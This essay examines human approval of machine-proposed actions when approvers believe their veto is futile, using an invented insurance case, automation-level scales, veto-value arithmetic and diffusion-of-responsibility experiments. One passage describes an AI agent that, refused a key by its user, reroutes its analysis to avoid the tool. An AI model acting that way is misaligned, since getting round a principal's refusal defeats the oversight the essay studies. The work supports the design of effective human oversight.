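# Human approval when the approver believes the machine will act anyway

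## What an approver decides, and why a veto can seem pointless

Human approval is a safeguard in which a person must consent to an action a computer has selected, or gets a chance to object to it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) often stop to ask their users for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the practice to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Human approval protects people only if a refusal changes what happens. Some approvers doubt that it does, and the doubt can affect both their answer and how responsible they feel for the result.

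In an invented case, an insurer pays for nurses to visit patients at home after a hospital stay, and its software proposes a date for each patient's visits to end. One patient, recovering from a broken hip, still has an open wound on his date. A reviewer at the insurer has to approve the decision to end his care. She reads the nurse's notes and thinks the decision is wrong, but she signs because she expects it to go through anyway. The last three times she refused, the patients lost their visits within the week.

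The reviewer is the *approver*: a person whose consent the insurer seeks before, or while, a machine acts. A *veto* is her refusal, meant to stop the action. Whether it does stop the action depends on the rest of the process. Her choice is *pivotal* if it settles the outcome, given what everyone and everything else does; that would be so if nobody else handled the file and the visits went on until she signed. Suppose instead that a colleague would sign tomorrow if she refused today. The end of the patient's care is then *overdetermined*: it has more than one sufficient cause, and taking away her signature leaves it in place. (Some philosophers keep that word for causes that operate together, such as two signatures on the same day, and treat the colleague in reserve as a different case. For a reviewer wondering whether to refuse, the two come to much the same thing.)

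Her *futility belief* is that a veto would not stop the action. This forecast can be wrong, and she can hold it with more or less confidence. Three patients lost their visits, which is some evidence for it, though two of them may have moved to a clinic. A veto may also lower the chance of harm without removing it, so the useful quantity is the difference made (Δ), which is the chance that care ends if she approves minus the chance that it ends if she refuses.

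*Diffusion of responsibility*, the fall in each person's felt responsibility when others could also act, is different from believing that a veto is futile. Suppose three reviewers receive the file and any one refusal keeps the nurse coming. None of them has grounds for thinking a veto futile, yet each may feel less responsible and leave the objecting to the other two. A lone reviewer whose refusals seem to have no effect believes a veto is futile but has nobody to share the responsibility with. The *replacement excuse*, "if I don't do it, someone else will", conflates the two. The speaker predicts that the outcome will be the same and asks to be excused from blame, but may still be to blame even if the prediction is true.

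### When the machine waits for an answer

How much a refusal can do depends first on what happens if the approver stays silent. The standard terms for this come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely operated undersea vehicles written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They set out ten levels, ranging from a human who does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer, to a computer that decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

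Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce the list in *Human control of AI systems*, and the levels that matter for approval are in the middle. At level 5 the computer "selects an action and implements it if human approves". For the insurer, this means the nurse's visits continue until the reviewer approves ending them, even if the reviewer falls ill or cannot decide.

At level 6, the computer selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". The visits now end at five o'clock on Friday unless she objects, so staying silent has the same effect as consenting.

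At level 7 the computer does the whole job and then reports. The reviewer receives a notice that the visits ended this morning. It is too late for a veto, and at best she can ask the insurer to restart them. How bad this is depends on how much of the harm can be reversed, and a week of missed wound care is only partly reversible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for how far to automate an action, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

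The difference between levels 5 and 6 is large for the discouraged reviewer. At level 6 she can act on her doubt by letting the Friday deadline pass without signing the file, while at level 5 she has to sign a decision she thinks is wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which analyses a person working with an autonomous weapon, assumes that the human has the final word at both levels. In its model, the levels differ only in whether the human must actively respond to implement the chosen action or can remain passive. That is reasonable for an approver who is present, has studied the case and knows that a veto will hold.

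The deadline for a veto also seems to have tightened in later versions of the scale. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint a condensed version in which level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" instead of "plenty of time". They also examined the original three-page table, which split each level into human and computer functions such as approving, starting and telling. They found that it allowed time to stop the action but listed no function for stopping it.

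Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale's relevance has waned even among its original authors. Newer schemes overlap with the scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. The agent contacts their "approver" only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, including the need for sign-off on a consequential action. Their "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still traces the history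 of such levels to Sheridan and Verplank before adopting the scheme of Feng and colleagues.

The most important detail in the 1978 table for a doubtful approver is probably its title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". A system can be at level 5, waiting for the reviewer's approval at one step, while the same outcome comes about through another. Most ways around a veto involve steps other than the one the approver can veto.

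### How an action survives a refusal

A veto can seem pointless when a timer lets actions proceed by default. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it, and treats approval of individual actions as unavailable when the available time is shorter. If forty files reach the insurer's reviewer at noon with a five o'clock deadline, and each takes twenty minutes, she can examine fifteen. The other twenty-five go through even if she would have rejected them. A process can also disregard the reviewer's answer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence. Their examples are stop buttons that malfunction and environments that ignore the human's actions by default.

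Resubmission takes longer. The refused proposal comes back with new wording or a slightly smaller cut, and one approval is enough, however many refusals came before it. Feng and colleagues describe a harmless version, in which an agent proposes to write its report in bullet points, the user rejects the format, and the agent offers others. That user objects to the form and gets a different one, whereas the insurer's reviewer objects to the substance. If her refusal to end the visits on the third of the month produces a proposal to end them on the fifth, she has gained the patient two days. Whether a resubmission is an evasion depends on whether anything bearing on her reason for refusing has changed. Once the wound has closed, for example, somebody should send the file back to her.

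The file can also go to another reviewer. Her veto can still affect the outcome if her refusal and reasons are attached, because the colleague then has an argument to answer. It has no effect if a clean copy goes to whoever is free. Two reviewers may even each approve because they expect the other to, and each may be right about the other. Neither could change the outcome alone, but if both refused, the patient would keep his nurse.

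Finally, another tool or system can bring about the outcome despite the veto. In another of Feng and colleagues' illustrations, an agent needs a key to use an analysis tool. If the user has no key and is unwilling to create one, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. This is sensible if the user merely lacks the key, but it defeats the user's purpose if they withheld the key because they objected to the analysis itself. In the insurer's case, the same thing can happen without sophisticated software. The reviewer's refusal remains in the review system and nobody overrules her, but the authorisation in the payment system still lapses on the predicted date, and the nursing agency stops sending anyone.

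An approver can see some of these routes more easily than others. A deadline appears on the screen, but a reviewer may have no way to see that an authorisation has lapsed. She learns only that patients lose their visits after she refuses. She can then be right that refusing won't save the visits but wrong about why, so she won't think to phone the payments office, which might have made her veto effective.

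### Telling futility apart from other reasons to approve

A signature doesn't show why the approver signed. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) sorts well-known failures of oversight into a structural cause (automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst), a behaviour (automation bias) and an institutional pattern (rubber-stamp review, which approves nearly everything without real examination). Any of these can affect an approver who doesn't doubt that a refusal would work.

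You can test for a futility belief by asking the approver whether they would have refused if their answer were final. The reviewer in the example would say yes, because she looked, disagreed, and approved only because she expected the machine to act anyway.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output because one thinks it is right. A reviewer with this bias sees the proposed date, assumes the software has learned from thousands of broken hips, and agrees. Making her answer final would change nothing, because she has no objection. It would be better to ask her whether she would have ended the care if the file had contained no recommendation.

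With *fatigue*, the approver does not look at the file. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe users who face one permission prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. One can check for this by asking the approver what in the file was a reason not to end the visits. An approver who cannot mention the open wound probably did not read about it.

*Obedience* is harder to separate from a belief that refusing is futile, because the obedient reviewer also thinks the decision is wrong. She signs because she feels ordered to, perhaps by a manager who wants the files closed. One test is to ask her whether she would have refused if the manager had told her that either answer was acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes conditions aimed at roughly this problem: overseers should know that they may override the system, and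 doing so should not harm their careers. Both conditions are worth having, but neither removes the belief that refusing is futile. A reviewer can know that she is free to refuse, fear nothing from her manager, and still expect her refusal to have no effect.

The answers to any of these questions can mislead. A tired reviewer may read the file only because she has been told her answer is final. A reviewer asked afterward has a motive to say that refusing seemed futile, since that sounds better than admitting she didn't look. To find out more reliably, an insurer could make refusals final for a random half of its reviewers, tell them so, and compare how often the two halves refuse. The reasons also become harder to separate over time. A reviewer who has seen her refusals reversed has less reason to study the next file, and after a year her belief that refusing is futile may be indistinguishable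 from fatigue.

It is still useful to distinguish true beliefs that a veto is futile from false ones, because the remedies differ. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who believes her veto is futile may lack either of the first two. If she is right, she lacks causal power, and the insurer has to repair the process. If she is wrong, she doesn't know that she has that power, and a record of what happened to the files she refused might be enough.

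### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on how people act when they think their veto is futile comes from settings similar to machine approval, such as group votes, button-press experiments and execution procedures. A major advantage of laboratory work is that the experimenter can tell participants exactly what a refusal will do, whereas the insurer's reviewer has to guess with each file.

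Studies of people overseeing machines tend to measure something related to, but different from, the effects of believing that a veto will be ignored. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to check an AI system's marks on student tests. Some felt useless or bored, and the researchers recommend that interfaces show how an intervention affects the final result. But nobody was discarding the participants' corrections, and they mostly complained that they were doing the grading over again.

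A drone experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), reported in *Don't blame me*, comes closer. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, but for some participants the software greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the available actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference.

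Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than one in fifty decisions. The researchers think this was because a rejection could not rescue the drone, which would make it much like a futile veto. But they did not ask participants what they expected a rejection to achieve, and in the first nine situations the software always left the correct action available. Participants may instead have seen nothing wrong with the actions the software left them.

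## How much a veto is worth when it may not hold

An approver who expects her veto to fail still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose the insurer's reviewer cares only about results. Refusing lowers the chance that the patient loses his nurse by Δ, so on average it prevents Δ times the harm. It also costs her something, perhaps an hour writing up her reasons and an awkward talk with her manager. She should refuse when

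Δ × harm > cost of refusing,

or, dividing both sides by the harm, when Δ is larger than the cost divided by the harm.

If the harm of ending the visits while the wound is open is 10,000, in any unit, and the harm of refusing is 50, the threshold is 50/10,000, or 0.005. A veto that saves the visits once in two hundred tries therefore prevents as much harm, on average, as refusing causes.

Political scientists have long used the same kind of rule to ask why anyone votes. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (Riker and Ordeshook, 1968) starts from earlier theorists' conclusion that the burden of voting usually outweighs the benefit a voter can expect. A citizen among millions has a minute Δ, but the reviewer has only a few colleagues, so hers may be larger, though still small.

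Suppose her refusal sends the file to one colleague, who approves with probability 0.9. The visits then end for certain if she signs and with probability 0.9 if she refuses, so Δ is 0.1. Refusing is worth 1,000, twenty times what it costs.

Suppose the insurer can resubmit the case to three such colleagues, one after another, until somebody signs. The patient keeps his nurse only if all three refuse, so Δ is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Refusing is then worth 10, and on results alone she should not refuse. With only two colleagues, Δ would be 0.01 and refusing would be worth 100, which is enough to justify it.

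That multiplication assumes that the colleagues decide independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same file. If every reviewer refuses the same 10% of files, those with a glaring problem, then the chance that three colleagues all refuse is 0.1, a hundred times the earlier figure. Real offices probably fall between these two cases. The office average may also be the wrong approval rate to use, because colleagues may approve 90% of all files but far fewer of those that mention an open wound, as this one does. A reviewer who uses the average will usually underestimate Δ for the files she most wants to refuse.

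### The same colleagues under different voting rules

Resubmission works like a voting rule that requires only one approval. Other rules give the same reviewers very different amounts of power. In the table, three reviewers see each file, and a given reviewer's two colleagues each approve it with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Her veto settles the outcome if | Δ | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
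| Any one approval ends the visits | both others refuse | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 |
| Two approvals end the visits | exactly one of the others approves | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 1,800 |
| All three must approve | both others approve | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 8,100 |

The benefit of refusing exceeds its cost of 50 in every row, by a factor of two in the first and more than 160 in the last. If the other two approvers become lax and start approving 99% of files, Δ falls to 0.0001 where one approval is enough but rises to 0.98 where all three must approve.

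Δ stays below 1 under all of these rules, but for different reasons. A veto is *futile* if the visits end in spite of it, and *redundant* if they would have continued without it. When one approval is enough, her veto is futile 99% of the time and never redundant. When all must approve, it is never futile, but it is redundant 19% of the time because somebody else has also refused. Her veto changes nothing in either case, but the difference would matter a good deal to the patient, who loses the visits only when the veto is futile.

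Approvers can confuse a veto that the machine will ignore with one that is redundant because another reviewer will object, since "it makes no difference what I do" is true of both. Where a single objection blocks the action, diffusion of responsibility can then lead reviewers to stop visiting, with each signing because she expects another to object.

### How a few approvals can unravel refusal

These sums treat the colleagues' approval rate as fixed, but the colleagues may be doing the same sum about her. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) models this situation. Eight people simultaneously choose whether to take €10 and agree to the killing of eight mice, or to refuse and earn nothing. If even one person accepts, all the mice are killed.

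Let the benefit of €10 be 1, and let c be how bad a person finds the death of the mice, in the same units. Let p be the probability she assigns to being pivotal, meaning that all seven others refuse. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die and she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, they die unless all the others refuse too, so she expects −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good when 1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p.

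So an approver refuses only if c is above 1/p, where p is the chance she gives to her decision being pivotal. The cut-off is 1 for somebody who decides alone (p = 1), 2 at p = 0.5, and 4 at p = 0.25. This is the reviewer's rule with p in place of Δ and c in place of the harm divided by the loss from refusing. The reviewer's c is 200, so she keeps refusing until p drops below 0.005.

The belief p has to come from somewhere, and in the model it comes from what the others do. Suppose a fraction d of people refuse on principle, and the rest take the money if their c is no higher than some cut-off k. Write F(k) for the share of these others whose c is at or below k. A randomly chosen person then refuses with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − F(k)), and all seven others refuse with that probability raised to the seventh power. In equilibrium everyone guesses correctly how the others behave and nobody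 wants to change, so the cut-off that people use has to match the chance of being pivotal that it produces:

k\* = 1 / [d + (1 − d)(1 − F(k\*))]⁷

Falk and colleagues estimated d and F from the choices and stated beliefs of participants in their experiment, and their estimates can be used to trace the unravelling step by step. About 9% of people would accept the death of eight mice for €10 if they were deciding alone. In a group of eight, the chance that the other seven all refuse is then 52%, so the cut-off rises from 1 to about 1.9 and 22% take the money. That lowers the chance of being pivotal to 17%, which raises the cut-off to nearly 6. Now 55% take the money, and the chance of being pivotal falls to 0.4%. One step later almost nobody refuses except on principle, even though everyone cares about the mice as much as they did at the start.

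People may not get that far. Falk and colleagues expected it to take time and experience. Their participants agreed to the killing more readily in groups than alone, but they stopped well short of that point.

The outcome depends on group size. With eight people, the equation has one solution, in which most people take the money. For groups of three, with eight mice still at stake, Falk and colleagues found three equilibria, in which 14%, 66% and 86% of people take the money. The middle one is a tipping point. If people expect fewer than about two thirds of the others to take the money, behaviour drifts down toward 14%, and almost two groups in three spare their mice. If they expect more, it drifts up to 86%, and hardly any group does. So the same three reviewers could settle into refusing or signing, depending on what they first expected of each other, and either habit would confirm that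 expectation.

All of this depends on one acceptance being enough. If everyone must approve, each approval makes the next person's refusal matter more, so the unravelling does not occur.

### Small chances and large harms

The easiest mistake with the rule is rounding a small Δ down to zero. If either of two colleagues can still approve the action after the reviewer refuses, her veto fails 99 times in 100, so Δ is 0.01. She will feel that it never works, but the expected benefit of refusing is still twice the downside. Experience is a poor guide here because, at this Δ, there is about a 60% chance that fifty refusals in a row all fail. The three failures that discouraged her are even weaker evidence, since a veto that holds one time in ten would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

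She may also be unsure how the process works, in which case she should average Δ over the possibilities rather than use the most likely value. Suppose she is 95% confident that three colleagues stand behind her and thinks there is a 5% chance that only one does. Refusing is worth 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The average is 59.5, so she should refuse even though she is nearly sure that refusing isn't worth it.

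People in laboratory votes tend to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance that their vote will decide the outcome. In a version of the experiment with charity donations instead of mice, Falk and colleagues put the true chance at about 0.2%, and participants believed it was many times higher. Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, also found that many people kept substantially overestimating their chance of being pivotal, although some learned from earlier results. This may not hold for approvers. The insurer's reviewer has watched her refusals fail one at a time, and her colleagues may have told her not to bother.

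People also forget to consider the size of the harm. "It won't change anything" describes only Δ, which has to be multiplied by the harm. With three colleagues behind her, refusing was worth 10. If an untreated infection could cost the patient his leg, and she puts that harm at 100,000, the same hopeless-looking veto is worth 100 and she should use it. Conversely, a veto with a 40% chance of success isn't worth 50 if it only prevents a harm of 100.

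The two halves often move in opposite directions, since an institution is more likely to ask for several signatures when a lot is at stake. Falk and colleagues built this into their design. A participant deciding alone held the life of one mouse, and a group of eight held eight. Someone who thinks eight deaths are eight times as bad as one therefore has as much reason to refuse in the group as alone, provided she puts her chance of being pivotal at one in eight or more. (As they point out, not everyone values mice in proportion to their number.)

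### Reasoning from the case in which the veto counts

So far the reviewer has been sure that ending the visits is wrong. Often she will only have a doubt, and then the voting rule affects how seriously she should take it.

Suppose that after reading the file, she thinks the decision is as likely to be a mistake as to be sound. Each of her two colleagues refuses 30% of mistaken decisions and 5% of sound ones. If any one approval is enough to end the visits, her answer matters only when both colleagues refuse, which they do for 9% of mistaken decisions and 0.25% of sound ones. In that case the probability of a mistake is 97%, so she should refuse, even though the file alone left her undecided. If all three must approve, her answer matters only when both colleagues approve. The probability of a mistake is then 35%, so she should give her doubt less weight than she was inclined to.

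Few people reason this way unaided. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested this with a voting task and found that between 50% and 80% of participants chose badly, depending on how much feedback they received. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), describes the task in detail. A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and the participant knows how many are of each colour. A computer draws one at random. The participant votes for red or blue without seeing the ball, and two programs that are given its colour also vote. If the ball is red, both programs vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability that the participant knows, and otherwise votes red. The participant earns $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour.

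She should vote blue every time, whether the jar holds seven red balls or any other number. If the ball is red, the programs already make up a majority for red, and her vote changes nothing. Her vote matters only if the programs disagree, which can happen only when the ball is blue.

Participants played 45 rounds. By round 40, 19% of the 60 who got no feedback had settled on the right vote, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result after each round. Most of the rest voted for the more common colour, the colour the programs were more likely to choose, or some mixture of the two. The jar and the programs' rule changed from round to round, which might have confused people, so Esponda and Vespa ran another test in which both stayed fixed, reported in the online appendix to their 2014 article. With feedback, 49% got it right, barely more than when the jar and rule changed.

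Another 58 people saw how the programs had voted before casting their own votes, and 78% chose correctly when the programs disagreed. Esponda and Vespa then asked the same people to advise somebody who would have to vote without seeing the programs' votes. Only 21% gave the right advice, which depended on imagining that the programs had disagreed.

Hints did little to improve voting. When the experimenters asked participants how likely the ball was to be blue if the programs disagreed, many answered correctly but kept voting as before. A written explanation of the correct vote worked better, raising the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57% among participants who received no feedback.

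Esponda and Vespa changed the question in a later paper, *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2023). They told people that the programs' joint choice would stand if the programs agreed, and asked for a vote to use if the programs disagreed. Wrong votes fell from 84.8% to 46%. Pointing out when the vote could matter, without asking people to choose for that case, made no significant difference. In *Cognitive Limitations* (2023), Niederle and Vespa call the problem a failure of contingent thinking, which they define roughly as choosing well when someone else lays out the relevant cases but badly when you have to find them yourself. The 46% who still voted wrongly must have had some other difficulty too.

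Uncertainty seems to be part of the problem. In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) had people bid for a company that was equally likely to be worth a little or a lot. As Niederle and Vespa describe it, the share of good bids more than doubled when both companies existed for certain and a single bid applied to each. A reviewer may likewise find "of every hundred patients you refuse to cut off, one keeps his nurse" easier to act on than "a 1% chance". This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved reviewing anybody's decisions. Still, an approver who asks herself "would I sign if both my colleagues had refused?" will probably reason better than one who only knows that her veto rarely counts.

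In an experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, people in mock juries voted against their own information when conviction had to be unanimous, but not under majority rule. This may be the sophisticated reasoning just described. Esponda and Vespa suggest another possibility: since a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, some people may vote to convict because they would rather not be the one who decides. If they are right, giving every approver a veto that holds may also make some of them reluctant to use it.

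### What a failed veto can still do

A veto can do some good even if the visits stop, but the calculation so far gives that good no value. If it is worth V, the reviewer should refuse when Δ × harm + V is greater than the cost. With three colleagues behind her, Δ × harm was 10, so she should refuse only if V is more than 40.

A veto can be worth using even if it will be overridden, because it can delay the decision. If the insurer needs two days to find somebody else to sign, the patient gets two more days of wound care. Suppose that losing twenty days of visits causes a harm of 10,000 and that each day matters equally. Two days are then worth 1,000, and the reviewer should refuse even if she is certain to be overruled. But a refusal doesn't help the patient if the machine resubmits within a second, and it does harm if it holds up a sound decision.

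A written refusal also leaves a record that the patient's family can use in an appeal. An auditor who finds thirty refusals that all mention open wounds may work out that the software ignores such wounds, and correcting that fault could matter far more than the original file. If the fault would harm a hundred future patients by 10,000 each, a refusal that raises the chance of a correction by only one in a thousand is worth 1,000. Such benefits are easy to invent, so a reviewer who counts on them should find out whether anybody reads the refusals, because this part of V is zero if nobody does.

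Finally, a refusal can influence the next person. Suppose a colleague refuses 10% of the time when given a clean copy and 50% of the time when shown the reviewer's reasons. Attaching the reasons then raises Δ from 0.1 to 0.5 and the worth of refusing from 1,000 to 5,000. This benefit belongs in Δ and should not be counted again in V. Even without reasons, the next reviewer can tell from a visible refusal that the decision hasn't yet gone through. If she is the last of three and can see that the other two refused, she is certain to be pivotal. Visible refusals can therefore reverse the unravelling that hidden choices produce.

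The limited evidence suggests that people overestimate how much their refusal will achieve. Falk and colleagues ran a version in which eight people chose in order, each seeing the earlier choices, and one selfish choice was enough to destroy a donation to charity. When the first person refused, the donation survived in two of 17 groups (12%). People choosing first had estimated their chance of being pivotal at 31% on average. Falk and colleagues think these people may have been too hopeful about setting an example. A 12% chance would still be far above the insurance reviewer's threshold of 0.5%.

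### Refusing whatever Δ is

Some people will object to the whole exercise. The reviewer might say that ending this man's care is wrong, that signing the file is taking part in it, and that her colleagues are responsible for what they would do tomorrow. On this view, she should not sign even if Δ is zero. Whether people who do sign are excused because a veto would be futile is a separate question, about blame.

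Falk and colleagues allow for two versions of the objection. In one, the person never agrees to the killing, whatever it costs her to refuse. In the other, she weighs the harm against the cost as if she were deciding alone, so she would agree if refusing cost more than the harm. They connect this version with Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The insurer's reviewer would refuse under either version, because a harm of 10,000 far outweighs a cost of 50.

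One could add a term for principle to the calculation. Theorists of voting did this when they added a D, for "citizen duty", to explain why people vote despite a tiny chance of changing the result. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short look back at the 1968 article of that name, recalls that the question soon arose whether the D had made voting rational "only by rendering the concept of rationality a tautology". The same worry applies here, because if a duty term can be as large as it needs to be, the rule would fit any refusal and so explain none. The principled refuser may also object that the term treats her principle as something that bad enough consequences could outweigh.

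A defender of the calculation can answer that principled refusals sometimes harm other people. If the insurer replaces the reviewer with somebody who signs everything, the patients whose files she might have stopped next year are worse off. This is a fair point when the threat is real, but a reviewer who wants to avoid an argument with her manager also has a strong motive to believe it.

Principled refusers also matter to people who care only about results, because their presence raises everyone else's Δ. Falk and colleagues estimated that 13.6% of their participants refused whatever they believed about the others, though a few may have misunderstood. Suppose each of the reviewer's two colleagues has a 13.6% chance of being such a person and otherwise signs everything. If one approval is enough, her refusal changes the outcome only when both colleagues also refuse, which has a chance of about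 1.8%. Refusing is then worth about 185, well over the 50 she loses by it, so she should refuse even though she doesn't share their principle.

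## Experiments where one person's refusal cannot stop the harm

In the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility, any participant could have prevented the harm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

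Falk and colleagues contrast bystander experiments like this one with their own mouse study. A bystander who decides to help knows that the victim will get help, but a participant in the mouse study could refuse the money and the mice might still die. Bystanders also have to work out whether there is an emergency, often while watching others do nothing. Participants in the mouse study knew what was at stake and could not see what anyone else chose.

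### Eight people and eight mice

In the mouse experiment, 252 people, most of them undergraduates, made their choices on computers in six rooms of a Bonn concert hall. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have the experimenters gas one mouse, or to earn nothing extra and let it live. The other 128 decided in 16 groups of eight, and if any member took the money, the experimenters would gas all eight of the group's mice. The instructions described the gassing in detail, and participants watched a video of it. They collected their money in sealed envelopes, so the person handing it over could not tell what they had chosen.

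When deciding alone, 46.0% of participants took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. If deciding in a group had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty-five, so the result is fairly weak evidence on its own.

All sixteen groups lost their mice, but this would probably have happened even if people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, which was 54% of the time. At that rate, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse is 0.7%. Likewise, if an insurer let any one of eight reviewers end a patient's care, nearly every patient would lose care even if each reviewer refused 54% of the time, both alone and in a group.

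The 12.6-point rise probably understates how much the group changed people's choices, because people in groups had eight mice to lose instead of one. Falk and colleagues expect that the rise would have been larger if each group had held a single mouse. (The mice were left over from breeding for laboratory research, and would all have died if the experiment had not taken place. Participants learned this only afterward, so it cannot be why they thought refusing was futile.)

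Right after choosing, people in groups estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to have taken the money, with a rank correlation of −0.54. This fits the idea that people approve because they believe refusal is futile. But people who took the money might have told themselves afterward that somebody else would have done it anyway. Or participants might have assumed that others chose as they had.

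Falk and colleagues checked for self-justification in a later experiment with charity donations. They paid 87 people who had no decision to make to estimate accurately a participant's chance of being pivotal. The participants' own estimates were about the same, if anything slightly higher, so as a group they were not exaggerating their powerlessness. This check cannot rule out that people assumed others were like them. Testing that requires an experiment that changes what people know about the others.

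In the mouse groups, 17.9% of participants who estimated a zero chance that their own choice would decide the outcome still refused the money. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the rest gave up €10 to stay out of a killing they were sure they couldn't prevent.

### Learning that a refusal achieves nothing

The charity experiment used 481 new participants and a different harm. Each person could keep €10 or let the experimenters give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everybody gave up the money and nothing if anyone kept it. In some groups, everyone chose at once. In others, people chose in turn and knew how many before them had kept the money. After learning whether their donation had gone through, the same groups chose again in a surprise second round.

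| How people decided | Kept the money, first round | Kept the money, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | less than 1 point higher |
| In a group of eight, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group of eight, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| The first person to choose in turn | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the first round, the gap between people choosing alone and people choosing all at once was 18.6 points. That gap was larger than the one with the mice and much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). None of the 15 groups that chose all at once saved its donation in either round.

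The second round matters most for approvers because it shows what people do after seeing a refusal fail. Among people choosing all at once, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points after one such failure. Repeating the choice alone changed almost nothing, so people weren't just getting used to keeping the money. Each ten-point drop in people's estimates of their own influence went with a rise of about four points in their chance of keeping the money in the second round.

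Participants still overestimated their influence in the second round. They estimated how many of the other seven would keep the money much better than they estimated the chance that none would. So a reviewer might know fairly accurately how often each of her colleagues signs, but badly misjudge how often all of them refuse. Overestimating their influence kept some participants refusing, and Falk and colleagues think selfish choices might have been even more common if beliefs had been realistic.

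Resentment may explain part of the rise. Somebody who gave up €10 in the first round found out that another group member had kept the money and prevented the donation. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that people might keep the money to avoid earning less than selfish group members, or because they feel betrayed by them.

The groups that chose in turn give clearer evidence that knowing about the others changes what people do. In the first round, 153 people found that somebody before them had already destroyed the donation, and 145 of them kept the money. Another 87 people found it intact, and only 28 of them (32%) kept the money, a smaller share than among people deciding alone. The experimenters assigned the order at random, so the people who found the donation gone were no more selfish to begin with, and almost all of them kept the money because there was no donation left to save.

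That is a little different from approving a harm that is still to come. Once the donation is gone, keeping the money hurts nobody. The reviewer's equivalent would be a notice that the visits have already ended, with a box to tick, whereas a reviewer who signs beforehand is the one who ends them, even if a colleague would have done it tomorrow. This may be why only 5% of people refused once the donation was gone, against three of the 17 people who chose at the same time as their group and put their chance of being pivotal at zero. (With numbers this small, it may also be luck.)

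People who chose first were more like the reviewer, since seven others could still undo their refusal. In the first round they kept the money about as often as people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't want the blame for being the first to destroy the donation. The first person to destroy it can never show that the others would have done so, because everyone afterward chooses with the donation already lost. By the second round, most of those who had given up the money had seen the donation fail anyway, which gave them a reason to expect failure again and an excuse to keep the money. Only two of the 30 groups kept their donation in each round.

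### When everyone agrees that approving is wrong

People might rely less on the thought that refusing is futile if they share a strong view that approving is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments on the replacement excuse, testing whether people act more selfishly when someone else will take the selfish option if they don't. In one experiment, similar in form to the mouse study, people could give up money to help pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. They did not find that people in groups were less likely to donate.

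The norm against keeping the money seems very strong in this case. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, asked 62 people how most others would judge someone who took 20 Swiss francs instead of having 60 francs donated for such an operation. All but one expected most people to call it socially inappropriate, and about half expected "very inappropriate".

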